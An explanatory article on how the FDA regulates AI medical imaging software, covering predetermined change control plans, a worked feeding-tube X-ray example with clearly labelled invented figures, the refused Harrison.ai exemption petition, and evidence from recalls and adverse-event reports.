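The plan allows the company to train the algorithm on more data, add views of the heart, improve how the software runs the algorithm, and make it faster. Each test set must contain a minimum share of new data, and the company may use a test set only a limited number of times for the same purpose. Otherwise, developers could keep adjusting the algorithm until it did well on one particular set of patients. The summary does not give these limits.

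The summary gives some of the pass marks. The main one is that the root mean square deviation between the software's ejection fraction and the cardiologists' must be below 9.2 percentage points when the software combines views. This deviation is a typical size of error that gives extra weight to large errors. In the test behind the earlier clearance, on 186 patients from three US hospitals, it was 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 6.6 to 7.7). An error of that size can turn a normal ejection fraction of 55% into a reduced one of 48%. An update with an error of 8 points would be worse than the existing version and could still meet the published pass marks. The summary describes its list as incomplete, so the full plan may rule this out.

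The special controls require the maker to:

- describe the algorithm, its limitations and its training data;
- test the software on data independent of the training data, with enough cases from important groups of patients and types of equipment;
- document the planned changes and the methods for developing and testing them;
- assess the risks of those changes and ways to reduce them;
- state on the label that the device has a change plan, describe the changes made so far and the current performance, and include a version history and an explanation of how users will learn of updates.

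The labelling rules go beyond those for Caption Guidance, whose category requires a change protocol but doesn't require the label to mention it. The FDA added them because a doctor who doesn't know the software has changed may misuse it, for instance by giving it the wrong kind of image.

In May 2026 the category still contained only one device, according to *FDA Product Code QVD*, a page on an unofficial database of FDA records. Caption Health had filed its request three months before Congress passed section 515C. Makers can now include a change plan in an ordinary 510(k), which is probably why no other company has used the new category.

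## A feeding-tube X-ray tool: how a Predetermined Change Control Plan works

Caption Health wrote its first change plan before the FDA had published any guidance on what a plan should contain. The agency's guidance now uses six made-up products to illustrate which changes a plan can cover. One is a program that analyses chest X-rays of hospital patients with feeding tubes. A feeding tube usually runs through the nose into the stomach, but it can end up in a lung, where liquid food can cause fatal pneumonia. An X-ray shows where the tube went. The program looks for tubes in the wrong place and moves those X-rays up the radiologist's queue, so it is triage software, like ContaCT.

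Once the product is on sale, the maker in the FDA's example wants to retrain the algorithm to catch more misplaced tubes and to make the program work with more kinds of X-ray machine. Each change could significantly affect how well the program works, so each would normally need a new 510(k). An authorised Predetermined Change Control Plan (PCCP) lets the maker release both without new 510(k)s, provided it makes them exactly as the plan describes.

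### The two versions of the guidance

The FDA issued the final guidance on 4 December 2024 and replaced it on 18 August 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. In the December version, the FDA took its definition of AI from Joe Biden's 2023 executive order and endorsed the principles of his White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. The FDA Group (2025), a private consultancy, reported in *RA/QA News Roll* that the agency had removed the references to Biden-era AI policy.

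The August version seems to keep the substance of the December one. It has the same three-part plan and six examples, and it still tells makers to assess the risk of unintended bias, according to Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. A company that had drafted a plan under the December version probably had little to rewrite.

Neither version binds makers, who can propose another approach. An authorised plan, however, becomes part of the device, and the company has to follow it.

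Regulators outside the US are also working on predetermined change control plans. In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum published a document on these plans that applies only to software changes, according to Regulatory Focus' *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

### Describing the changes

A plan consists of a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. In the description, the maker lists each change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. For example, "raise sensitivity from 85% to 90%, with specificity no more than two points lower" is specific enough to test, but "improve the algorithm over time" would be too vague.

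The FDA names three kinds of change that may be suitable:

- better accuracy from retraining on more data of the same type;
- new sources of the same input, such as another make of scanner, or a limited new input such as the patient's age;
- better performance in a subgroup of the patients the device already covers, once the maker has enough data on them.

The FDA gives no numbers for its feeding-tube program, so the figures in the table are invented. The table shows the core of a possible plan, in a layout like the one the FDA suggests for linking each change to its methods.

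| | Higher sensitivity | More X-ray machines |
|---|---|---|
| Planned change | From 85% to 90% | Two more brands |
| Data | New X-rays from eight hospitals for training and from four others for testing | X-rays from each new brand, with a separate test set for each |
| Retraining | After collecting 2,000 new X-rays of misplaced tubes | Only if the current model fails on a new brand |
| Test | 400 misplaced and 2,000 correctly placed tubes | Accuracy equivalent to that on the current machines |
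| Release | Same version for every hospital, with new accuracy figures on the label | New list of compatible machines on the label |

### Collecting data and retraining

The modification protocol describes how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It is the most important part of the plan because the FDA does not see the test results before the maker releases the update. The maker must still produce the evidence it would otherwise have submitted, and keep it on file.

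As in an ordinary submission, the maker should keep its test images away from the developers, in this case from the start of data collection. If it plans to reuse a test set, the FDA asks how it will keep the developers from learning too much about those images. The agency also asks how the data will stay current if conditions change, such as when hospitals switch to a new type of tube that looks different on an X-ray.

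The protocol must also specify the reference standard. For the feeding-tube program, three radiologists could each mark where the tube ends, with the majority deciding. As in any submission, the maker should explain how the radiologists reach their answers. The FDA also asks whether any part of this process will be automatic, which matters more now that a maker can have a language model label thousands of X-rays from radiologists' written reports. The FDA has set no accuracy threshold for language models used as judges, according to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026). But in a 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the agency said it expects language models used as adjudicators to be independent, as it does other adjudicators.

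The maker states what triggers retraining and which parts of the software it may change. The trigger might be a certain amount of new data, a set date, or a drift in the incoming images away from those the model learned from. The maker should also explain how it will limit overfitting, which happens when a model learns quirks of its training images that don't carry over to new patients. If only the tube detector changes, the maker needs to check that the software that reorders the queue still works.

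### Testing the retrained model

Suppose the retrained model finds 364 of the 400 misplaced tubes in the test set, or 91%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 88% to 93%, so the result clearly beats the 85% baseline but does not show that the true sensitivity is at least 90%. Whether the maker may release the model depends on which criterion it wrote into the plan.

| Criterion in the plan | Result (invented) | Release? |
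|---|---|---|
| Lower end of the interval above the 85% baseline | About 88% | Yes |
| Measured sensitivity of at least 90% | 91% | Yes |
| Lower end of the interval at least 90% | About 88% | No |

In the FDA's example, the maker plans to increase sensitivity to z% "with appropriate confidence intervals". That phrase could describe more than one of these criteria, so a real plan would have to be more exact.

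The strictest criterion requires either a higher measured sensitivity or a much larger test set. With 400 misplaced tubes, the model would need to find about 372 of them (93%). If its measured sensitivity stayed at 91%, the maker would need about 3,500 misplaced tubes to bring the lower end of the interval up to 90%. A criterion based only on measured sensitivity needs fewer tubes but is easy to pass by luck. A model with a true sensitivity of 88% has roughly one chance in eight of finding at least 360 of 400 tubes (90%). If the maker tried five such models, each on a fresh test set, there would be about an even chance that at least one would pass.

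For triage software, beating the baseline seems a reasonable criterion, since a radiologist reads every X-ray anyway and any real improvement gets some patients seen sooner. The label should then report the measured figure and its interval, without claiming that the program has reached 90%. Most importantly, the maker should choose the criterion before it sees the result. Otherwise it could pick whichever one the model passes.

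A single sensitivity figure can also hide losses. Suppose the original version finds 340 of the same 400 tubes. The new version finds 30 that the original missed but misses 6 that the original found, for a net gain of 24. If the two versions were equally good, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. But if all 6 newly missed tubes were the same type, patients at a hospital that uses that type might be worse off after the update. The FDA asks makers to identify the high-risk patient groups and types of equipment that they need to check.

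The maker must also show that the change hasn't made the tool worse in other ways. Suppose the original specificity was 90%, so the invented plan allows no less than 88%. The new model correctly leaves 1,796 of the 2,000 X-rays with well-placed tubes unflagged, or 89.8%. It passes because the lower end of the confidence interval, about 88.4%, is above 88%. A hospital that takes 10,000 of these X-rays a year, 200 of them showing a misplaced tube, could expect the new version to flag about 182 of the misplaced tubes instead of 170, and about 1,000 correctly placed ones instead of 980.

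The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the latest modified version. Comparing it with the original guards against the gradual decline in performance that a chain of predicates can allow.

The program's accuracy on the additional X-ray machines has to be statistically equivalent to its accuracy on the current ones, which is harder to show than the absence of a significant difference. If the program finds 18 of 20 misplaced tubes on a new machine, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 70% to 97%, so the program could be missing as many as 30% of misplaced tubes on that machine. To show equivalence, the maker has to decide in advance how large a difference would be acceptable and collect enough images to rule out a larger one.

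If the model fails a test, the maker should record the failure and not release the change. The maker may repeat the test if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a fault in the computer that ran it. If the model beat the baseline but missed the strictest criterion, the maker can also submit it to the FDA in an ordinary 510(k), since using a plan is optional. The FDA would then judge the improvement itself.

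Fibresolve, software for diagnosing a scarring disease of the lungs called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is a real example. Its maker updated it under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original De Novo request. The new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original, according to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. The company kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and checked that the new version didn't perform meaningfully worse than the previous one for any subgroup. A plan like this protects users against a bad update, but it doesn't guarantee that an update improves the product.

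### Releasing an update and telling users

In the last part of the protocol, the maker explains how it will install the update, protect it against cyberattack, watch for problems afterwards and, where possible, return hospitals to the previous version.

For any AI device with a plan, the FDA recommends much the same labelling as it requires for Caption Health's measuring software, including the changes made so far and the current accuracy. The maker should also state on the label that the program uses machine learning and describe the data behind each update. It should leave out planned changes that it hasn't released, because a hospital might otherwise use the program with an X-ray machine that the program doesn't support yet. New versions generally need a new unique device identifier, the code hospitals and regulators use to track a device.

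The FDA also asks whether users can refuse an update, and whether the maker will run older images through the new version and tell doctors about results that differ. Rerunning old X-rays would achieve little for the feeding-tube program, because a radiologist has already read them. For autonomous software like IDx-DR, rerunning old images could find patients who were wrongly told to come back in a year because of the earlier version's result.

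### The impact assessment

In the impact assessment, the maker describes the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the planned tests will control the risks. The maker compares the device after each change with the original, then considers how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect would be.

The two changes in the feeding-tube plan could easily interfere with each other. Training on images from the new machines might make the model slightly worse on the old ones. If the 400 misplaced tubes in the sensitivity test all came from the old machines, the 91% sensitivity might not hold on the new ones. A sensible maker would test the final model on every supported machine, even if each change worked separately.

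The maker writes the assessment before the new model exists, so it is partly a forecast. It can show that the maker has considered the likely problems, but only the tests and later monitoring can reveal unexpected ones. The FDA is therefore cautious about plans that include many changes or describe them vaguely.

### Changes outside the plan

The FDA then extends its example by having the maker use the same X-ray database to train the model to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). The new function has the same sensitivity and specificity as the tube detector, but the maker still needs a new submission because the plan doesn't mention collapsed lungs.

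Equal accuracy isn't enough, because nothing in the plan deals with collapsed lungs. The three radiologists in the invented plan marked the ends of tubes, which doesn't help decide whether a lung has collapsed. A collapsed lung can also be more urgent, and the tool would start changing the order in which radiologists read X-rays of patients who have no feeding tube.

The maker probably couldn't have avoided this by adding collapsed lungs to the original plan. Planned changes must keep the device within its intended use and, in general, within its indications for use. The FDA says most changes to the indications would be difficult to assess in advance, but it allows exceptions, such as naming an additional device that works with the software.

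Four of the FDA's other made-up products show where it draws the line.

| Product | Change the plan covers | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm software for intensive care | Fewer false alarms without a meaningful loss of sensitivity | Predicting that a patient will become unstable before it happens |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Better settings for patients with a particular disorder | The same change, tested against a different reference standard from the planned one |
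| Software that highlights abnormalities in shoulder ultrasound | Higher sensitivity and specificity | A claim of better results in some of the children already covered |
| Imaging system sold with a drug that helps reveal cancer | Faster detection | Use in patients outside the intended population |

The ventilator example is the strictest, because the change was in the plan and only the method of checking it was different. The ultrasound example is also strict, because the maker has improved results for children whom the device already covers but can't say so on the label without review, since it hadn't planned that claim.

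When the maker submits the collapsed-lung function, it has to summarise the updates it has already made under the plan. The FDA says it doesn't intend to review again whether those updates were adequate, though it needs to understand the device's current performance. Once the FDA has looked at the whole device and cleared the new submission, competitors can use the updated program as a predicate, including any updates the agency never examined individually. Until then, section 515C makes them compare their products with the version the FDA cleared before any changes under the plan.

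### Automatic and site-specific updates

The maker must say in the plan whether updates will be manual or automatic. In a manual update, people review the new model and decide whether to release it. In an automatic update, the software changes itself, which the FDA also calls "continuous learning". The maker must also say whether every hospital will get the same version or the program may adapt to a single hospital or patient.

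The FDA says it will consider plans for automatic updates, but that they add complexity. It encourages makers to limit how far the software can change by itself and to discuss such plans with the agency before applying. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* states that an authorised plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning.

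Automatic learning would be difficult for the feeding-tube program because it would need a correct answer for every new X-ray without asking a panel of radiologists. It could take the answer from the hospital radiologist's report, but that radiologist has already seen the program's flag. If the flag sometimes influences the report, the program would be learning partly from its own output and could reinforce its own mistakes. It would also need fresh test images and a rule that stopped an update when accuracy fell.

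Adapting the program to one hospital could help if, for example, the hospital takes most of its X-rays with portable machines. But a hospital with 20 misplaced tubes a year would need 20 years to collect 400 of them for a test. Hospitals would also end up with different versions of the same product, so the FDA wants the label to include changes made for a particular site. The FDA's ventilator example allows site-specific improvements, and only the hospitals concerned receive the update.

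It isn't clear from the public record whether the FDA has authorised any imaging device to update itself automatically. In its coverage of the December 2024 guidance, Healthcare Dive described the AI devices then on the market as locked. According to *AEGIS*, marketed devices are "generally locked" after authorisation, so there may be exceptions. The known imaging plans also suggest that devices are locked. Caption Guidance's plan ruled out learning in the field, and Fibresolve's update was a new locked version.

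### Departing from the plan

If a maker departs from the plan, for instance by skipping a required test, its device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded," as the FDA warned Caption Health. These are legal terms and don't mean anyone has tampered with the software. Selling such a device across state lines is illegal, and the FDA can seize it or ask a court to stop the sales.

In the invented example, releasing the 91% model under a plan with the strictest criterion would break the law, even though the model is better than the one on sale. The company could legally keep selling its current model, because it doesn't have to use its plan. If a company thinks a departure from its plan is too small to matter, the FDA strongly encourages it to talk to the agency before going ahead. A company usually needs a new submission to change the plan itself, as Caption Health did.

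The maker must also carry out every update under its quality system, the procedures that device companies must follow when designing and changing products. The FDA may refuse to clear a plan in a 510(k) if the company's record shows quality failures that could seriously endanger health. This power matters because the agency relies on the company to run its own tests honestly and stop a release that fails.

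### Few makers use plans

In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) used FDA databases to identify 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which 43 (5.4%) had an authorised plan. They dated the earliest to the third quarter of 2023, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The count appears to miss at least one device, since the FDA authorised Caption Health's measuring software with a plan in February 2023. A few missing devices would not change the conclusion that most makers go without a plan.

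A 2026 preprint, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, found 34 radiology AI devices with plans up to April 2026, compared with 870 unique radiology AI devices on the FDA's list, or about 4%. Use is growing from this low level, as the FDA cleared 22 of the 34 in 2025 alone. If radiology accounted for its usual three-quarters of the AI devices that the FDA authorised that year, about 9% of the radiology devices authorised in 2025 had plans.

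Dabek and colleagues called the low use a possible missed opportunity and attributed it to "unidentified barriers". They noted that the process seemed accessible to makers with different levels of experience, so inexperience is probably not the main obstacle. Timing is surely part of the explanation, since the FDA finalised its guidance only in December 2024 and companies need time to design a plan and submit it with a product.

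Makers may also have practical reasons not to include a plan. A company has to write detailed tests for changes it may never make, and questions about the plan could slow down the review of the product. The FDA says it may clear a device without its plan if it can't resolve the problems with the plan, so the product could still reach the market, but the work on the plan would be wasted. Once a plan is in place, carelessly departing from it can make the product illegal. For a company that updates its algorithm once every two years, an ordinary 510(k) with a 90-day target may be easier.

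A plan may not be able to cover the changes that matter most commercially. A hospital may pay more for a program that finds collapsed lungs as well as misplaced tubes, but probably not for a rise in sensitivity from 85% to 91%. If timing is the main reason few companies use plans, that obstacle should fade as more of them learn how to write one. If the main reason is the limits on new uses, many companies will continue to do without plans.

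### What the public can see

The FDA recommends that a device's public summary describe the planned changes, the test methods, the performance requirements for releasing an update and how users will be told about it. Makers may leave out trade secrets. Dabek and colleagues reported in a letter that 72% of the public records for devices with change control plans covered all four elements they looked for.

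| Element | Share of plans that publicly report it |
|---|---|
| List of changes | 90% |
| Protocol for making and testing them | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |

Among the devices with a notification plan, 70% used changes to the label or instructions, 33% used messages in the software, 30% used direct correspondence, and 18% used release notes. More than half (55%) used more than one method. A radiologist who has used a program for two years has little reason to reread the instructions, so a change to them is easy to overlook.

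A summary can mention an element without describing it. In the radiology preprint, reviewers scored the summaries on an eight-point scale based on the FDA's guidance. The average was 5, and scores ranged from 0 to 8. None of the public summaries described continuous monitoring of performance or the amount of drift that would trigger retraining. For nine of the 34 devices, the FDA's public database and the device's own summary disagreed, so the reviewers had to resolve the differences by hand. They argue that the FDA should require standardised reporting of these controls as a condition of authorising a plan.

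A plan may include a trigger that its public summary omits. FDA reviewers see the whole plan, and a company may have good reasons not to show competitors how it collects data and retrains its models. Still, a hospital has few other ways to detect a decline in accuracy. According to *AEGIS*, the FDA's adverse event database does not capture a gradual decline because makers don't have to report it.

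Publishing more of the test criteria would do makers little harm. A hospital that reads in a summary that the feeding-tube program "may be retrained to improve sensitivity" can't tell whether a new version has to beat the old one, reach 90% in a single test, or reach 90% with the uncertainty taken into account. The company could publish that rule without revealing anything about its training data or the design of its model.

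## The Harrison.ai petition: should each new algorithm need its own review?

A change plan lets a maker improve what its software already does, but a new use still needs its own submission. In October 2025 Harrison.ai, an Australian company that sells software for chest X-rays and brain CT scans, asked the FDA to waive that rule for makers that already had a 510(k) clearance. The FDA refused on 1 April 2026. The main disagreement was over whether monitoring a product after it goes on sale can replace the FDA's review beforehand.

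### What the petition would have changed

The petition covered the CADe, CADx, CADe/x and CADt categories. According to the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*, the affected products made up about 15% of the clearances on the FDA's list of AI devices. A maker with clearance for one triage program (CADt) could have sold others without a new 510(k). A maker with clearance in any one of the other three categories could have sold new products in all three. The maker of a program that circles nodules on chest X-rays could therefore have started selling software that rates how suspicious a lump looks on a breast MRI scan, without first showing the FDA any results.

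In return, Harrison.ai offered new special controls, which the American College of Radiology (2026), a professional body with more than 40,000 members, summarised in its comments. A maker using the exemption would have to:

- monitor the product's performance after sale, following a written plan;
- let hospitals export and retrieve the software's results;
- put the instructions for use inside the program itself;
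- sell only to sites that train their staff on the device, and whose qualified users can interpret the images without it.

The exemption would have removed only the FDA's review of the evidence before sale. The special controls would have stayed, so a maker of detection software would still have needed evidence that doctors read images better with it. The rules on manufacturing quality, complaints, recalls and inspections would also have stayed, and any maker could still have chosen to file an ordinary 510(k).

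The FDA may exempt a Class II device from 510(k) review if it finds that the review isn't necessary to assure safety and effectiveness. Its notice of the petition in the Federal Register (2025) lists the factors it generally considers:

- whether this type of device has a significant history of misleading claims or inherent risks;
- whether the characteristics that make it safe and effective are well established;
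- whether users would readily notice a harmful change before it hurt anyone, or the change would add little risk;
- whether changes would be likely to put the device in a different class.

Under the same law, a petition is granted automatically if the FDA doesn't answer within 180 days. For this petition, the deadline was around 20 April 2026.

Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* reports that the petition built on a proposal from the first Trump administration. This was probably the January 2021 notice that would have permanently exempted some devices and software from review, after a temporary relaxation during the pandemic. AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software* reported that the Biden administration dropped the notice, complaining that its predecessor had published it "without adequate scientific support".

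### Shortages, slow adoption and repeated reviews

Harrison.ai argued that American patients were missing out on software that doctors elsewhere already use. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, a post published after the decision, the company cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 US radiologists by 2033. It also says AI helps with only about 1% of US diagnostic radiology tasks, far less than is routine in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region.

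The company blamed the need to clear products a few findings at a time. It describes software that checks a chest X-ray for more than 100 findings at once, but its nine US clearances cover 13 findings on chest X-rays and brain CT scans. At that rate, a product with 100 findings would take about 70 clearances. Harrison.ai wanted makers to be allowed to test many findings in one study, which it considered closer to how radiologists work.

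The gap in available products seems real, since other makers also told the FDA that their US versions were narrower than their European ones. It's less clear that FDA review is the main reason American radiologists use little AI. ImageChecker had to take a harder route than 510(k), and it still spread quickly once Medicare raised its payment for the product. The American College of Radiology says hospitals today get no dedicated payment for checking and monitoring AI products.

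The shortage is also a weak argument for this exemption. A radiologist still has to read every image that detection software marks, so the software may improve the reading without saving time. Triage software changes the order of the queue but not its length. The comparison with other countries covers which products are on sale, not whether they have made patients in London or Sydney healthier.

### What commenters told the FDA

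The FDA received more than 45 comments by the deadline of 27 February 2026. Most opposed the exemption, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The table gives some of the positions, most of them from Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*.

| Commenter | Position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lunit, a maker of radiology AI | For | Repeated reviews of experienced makers cost a lot and add little safety |
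| Quibim, another maker | For, with safeguards | Doctors get separate tools for single findings |
| American College of Radiology | Ten changes if the FDA grants it | One clearance may say little about the next product |
| Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) | Against | AI failures can go unnoticed |
| Coalition for Health AI, which represents nearly 3,000 organisations | Against | Review filters out weak algorithms |
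| RevealDx, a maker | Against | Monitoring after sale is not well established |
| Patient Alliance for Safe Imaging | Against | Patients suffer when a diagnosis is missed |

Makers on both sides had commercial interests. The exemption would have favored established companies, because a newcomer would still have needed a first clearance. Lunit presented this as a benefit that would keep unproven makers out.

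RSNA (2026) asked the FDA to decline the petition. It argued that software failures may go unnoticed, because a missed finding or a delayed diagnosis doesn't look like a broken machine. It also argued that a model tested in one hospital can do much worse in another, and that a company's success with mammograms is weak evidence of its skill with lung nodules. RSNA agreed with Harrison.ai that rules written for unchanging devices suit AI badly. It wanted the FDA to require change plans and to let radiologists, as well as makers, report declining performance directly to the agency.

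Members of the American College of Radiology had serious concerns about the petition, though the College did not ask the FDA to deny it. They worried that many new products might arrive faster than the FDA could deal with problems, and that the public would lose the 510(k) summaries, its main source of information on how a device performed in tests. They also worried that a company might get a simple product cleared only to qualify for the exemption on a harder one.

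To prevent this, the College suggested that the earlier clearance match the new product in device type, scan type and technology. Experience with detection on chest CT scans could count towards abdominal CT scans, but a clearance for chest X-rays could not count towards chest CT. The College also wanted makers to join an independent national registry that compares performance between hospitals. This is a good idea, though the College had an interest in it because it runs such a registry.

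Innolitics (2026), a consultancy, sorted 20 of the comments into six in favour, eight in favour with conditions and six against. These 20 are fewer than half of the comments, but they suggest that a narrower exemption would have had more support.

### Why the FDA refused

In its 16-page reply, the FDA first rejected the idea that one clearance proves a maker's competence. Carey quotes the agency as saying that a company with a clearance may not even have "experience with" the processes used to develop the cleared device, for example because it bought the product from another firm. The FDA added that much of the work doesn't carry over from one use to the next, including choosing clinical experts, collecting images and setting the reference standard. The feeding-tube program had the same problem with collapsed lungs.

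The agency then looked at every 510(k) it had cleared over several years under one product code for detection or diagnosis software. It had put all of them on hold, stopping its review until the maker answered its questions. According to Carey, each hold was at least partly about the methods or results of performance testing, and many of the makers already had a clearance for similar software. But Harrison.ai says performance testing was the reason for most of the holds.

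The FDA also objected to treating detection and diagnosis as interchangeable. To test a program that finds nodules, a maker needs X-rays with and without nodules and must check whether the program's marks are in the right places. To test a program that scores a nodule the doctor has already found, the maker needs many nodules that biopsies have shown to be cancerous or harmless. Harrison.ai had argued that the special controls for the three categories were largely the same. The controls are similar, but they specify only the kind of evidence required, and a company that can produce that evidence for detection may have no biopsy data.

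Harrison.ai and the FDA also disagreed on the factor of whether users would notice harmful changes. Harrison.ai had claimed that radiologists would readily detect them by looking at the images or through routine testing. The FDA answered that in breast screening a radiologist often can't tell a correct mark from a false alarm without a biopsy. For an individual patient, an error may become clear only after it has contributed to a wrong diagnosis.

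This is the agency's best argument, because it applies no matter how experienced the maker is. Its strength depends on the finding, though. A radiologist who looks where the software points can usually tell right away whether a feeding tube is misplaced, but not whether a small shadow is cancer. In both cases, it is hard to notice when the software misses something.

The FDA's last objection was that makers would decide for themselves what monitoring was proportionate to the risk, and the petition gave the agency no way to evaluate their plans. Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, reported that the FDA considered the exemption against the public interest and legally impossible. Presumably, the wording of the law meant that once the FDA had concluded that review was necessary for safety and effectiveness, it couldn't grant an exemption to relieve a shortage of radiologists. The FDA suggested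 that makers use change plans and early meetings with the agency instead.

### Harrison.ai's reply

Harrison.ai said the petition had at least put the problem on the public record. It argued that change plans don't solve the problem, because the FDA would still ask for too much evidence for a product with many findings. The company also drew the opposite lesson from the holds, suggesting that if every submission ran into trouble, even those from makers with an earlier clearance, the FDA's expectations might be at fault.

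The figure is consistent with both explanations. It does count against the petition's central assumption, since makers with a clearance apparently didn't avoid holds, although some holds may have been much more serious than others. Whether the holds protected patients depends on how the makers responded. If they dropped a finding that performed badly, or supplied new data showing lower accuracy, the review was useful. If they only reanalysed the same data and sold the same product, the review mostly just delayed it. Harrison.ai asked the FDA to start tracking how often makers narrow their products in response to the agency's feedback, which would help to settle the question.

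The company also endorsed other commenters' proposals, including one to accept standalone tests instead of reader studies as the main evidence. The American College of Radiology had suggested something similar for software that only qualified readers would use. Relying mainly on standalone tests would be risky for detection software, since ImageChecker did well in them but did not clearly help radiologists in clinics.

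Harrison.ai also wanted the FDA to accept more test data from outside the US. This is easier to defend for tests of standalone accuracy, provided the patients and scanners are similar to those in the US, than for reader studies, because radiologists work differently in different countries. The company also asked the FDA to count time saved as a clinical benefit, which seems fair if the maker shows that doctors who read faster don't miss more.

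### What recalls reveal

Studies of recalls give some idea of how often cleared AI devices go wrong. A recall may be only a correction, such as a software update, that leaves the product on the market.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched the FDA's list of AI devices with its recall database. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is a similar study with data up to August 2024.

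| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI devices studied | 950 | 903 |
| Devices with a recall | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Timing | 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance | Median of 15 months after authorisation |
| Devices without a reported clinical test | 2.8 times the odds of a recall (1.6–4.7) | 7.8% recalled, against 2.6% of those with a study |

Lee and colleagues found that errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the 182 recalls, counting each device in each recall separately. The share of recalls that came in the first year was about twice that for all 510(k) devices. But *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.8% of AI devices had been recalled, a lower rate than for other devices cleared through 510(k).

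The link between recalls and missing clinical tests is uncertain evidence for stricter review, because many of these devices are machines that contain AI, and machines have more ways to fail. Ren and colleagues found recalls for 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of software sold alone. After allowing for other differences, they found that devices whose files had no information about a clinical study had a recall rate 1.39 times as high as devices whose files did. The interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference. Lee's team did not adjust for hardware, which could explain part of the stronger link it found.

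In radiology there were 30 recalls among 692 devices, or 4.3%. This rate doesn't give either side in the dispute much support. Almost all the recalled devices had already passed an FDA review, so the recalls include faults that got past reviewers but not those that reviewers stopped. Nobody has a comparable group of unreviewed products. The low rate for software alone is also hard to interpret, because a maker can recall a product only after someone notices a fault.

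### Gaps in the reports of harm

The FDA learns about faults after sale mainly from a database called Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE). Makers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they recurred. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 cleared AI devices.

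Few of the reports concern the software in Harrison.ai's petition. A system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor account for 594 of them, or 63%. Only one of the petition's six product codes appears, a code for triage software with two reports. So few reports from so many hospitals probably mean that serious mistakes are going unreported. Detection software misses some cancers by design, and the FDA warned in 2022 that doctors were misunderstanding stroke alerts.

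The American College of Radiology's explanation is that radiologists who disagree with the software write their own conclusions in the patient's report and move on, since stopping to file a complaint would interrupt their work. Babic and colleagues point out that a doctor who finds a product useless may just ignore it, which isn't a reportable event either.

The reports that do exist often lack basic facts. None of the 943 included the location of the event, and 73% omitted whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. Some also attribute the event to the wrong cause. In January 2019 a patient got a negative result from HeartFlow Analysis, which uses CT scans to assess blood flow in the heart's arteries. The patient later had serious chest pain, and doctors discovered that the result was wrong. HeartFlow's investigation found that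 one of its analysts, not the software, had made the mistake, but the database lists the event as a device injury.

Even with better forms, MAUDE could not reveal a gradual decline in accuracy, because it collects reports of individual cases. A program with 90% sensitivity is expected to miss one cancer in ten, so a single miss may not mean that its accuracy has fallen.

### Could monitoring replace review?

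Suppose a new detection program has a sensitivity of 90% in its maker's tests but only 80% in ordinary use, perhaps because the test images were too easy. Suppose also that 5 in every 1,000 scans show the disease. A hospital monitoring the program would need about 85 confirmed cases, or 17,000 scans, to have an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall with a standard statistical test.

A hospital that takes 10,000 of these scans a year would need about 20 months to collect enough of them. In that time the program would miss about 17 cases instead of the expected 8 or 9. If 50 such hospitals pooled their results, they would have enough scans in under two weeks. But they would still have to find out which patients had the disease, and doctors may not discover a missed cancer until the next screening or the first symptoms.

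To test its software before sale, a maker needs a similar number of cases but can take them from archives where the diagnosis is already known, and no patient's care depends on the result. The petition would still have required makers to run such tests. But a maker could test badly without realising it, and the FDA's record of holds suggests that this may be common. A reviewer can spot a flawed test in a few months, while monitoring would reveal it only through missed diagnoses.

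Monitoring does catch problems that no review can foresee, such as a hospital's new scanner or doctors who use the product in the wrong way. In Ren's study, the problems most often reported for recalled devices were with how people used them, affecting 12 of the 43 devices. This is a good reason to add monitoring to review, and the FDA has started to look into how to do so. On 30 September 2025, three weeks before the petition, it asked the public for practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in real use and to detect a decline, according to Newberger's *Request for Comments* (2025). The questions covered performance measures, data sources, and what should trigger a response, according to In Compliance Magazine's *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

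The replies showed little agreement. Industry groups wanted the FDA to rely on existing controls, while the American Hospital Association asked it to adapt adverse event reporting to AI, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. Harrison.ai was therefore asking the FDA to rely on monitoring that the agency was still trying to define, so the FDA was right to refuse the petition as written.

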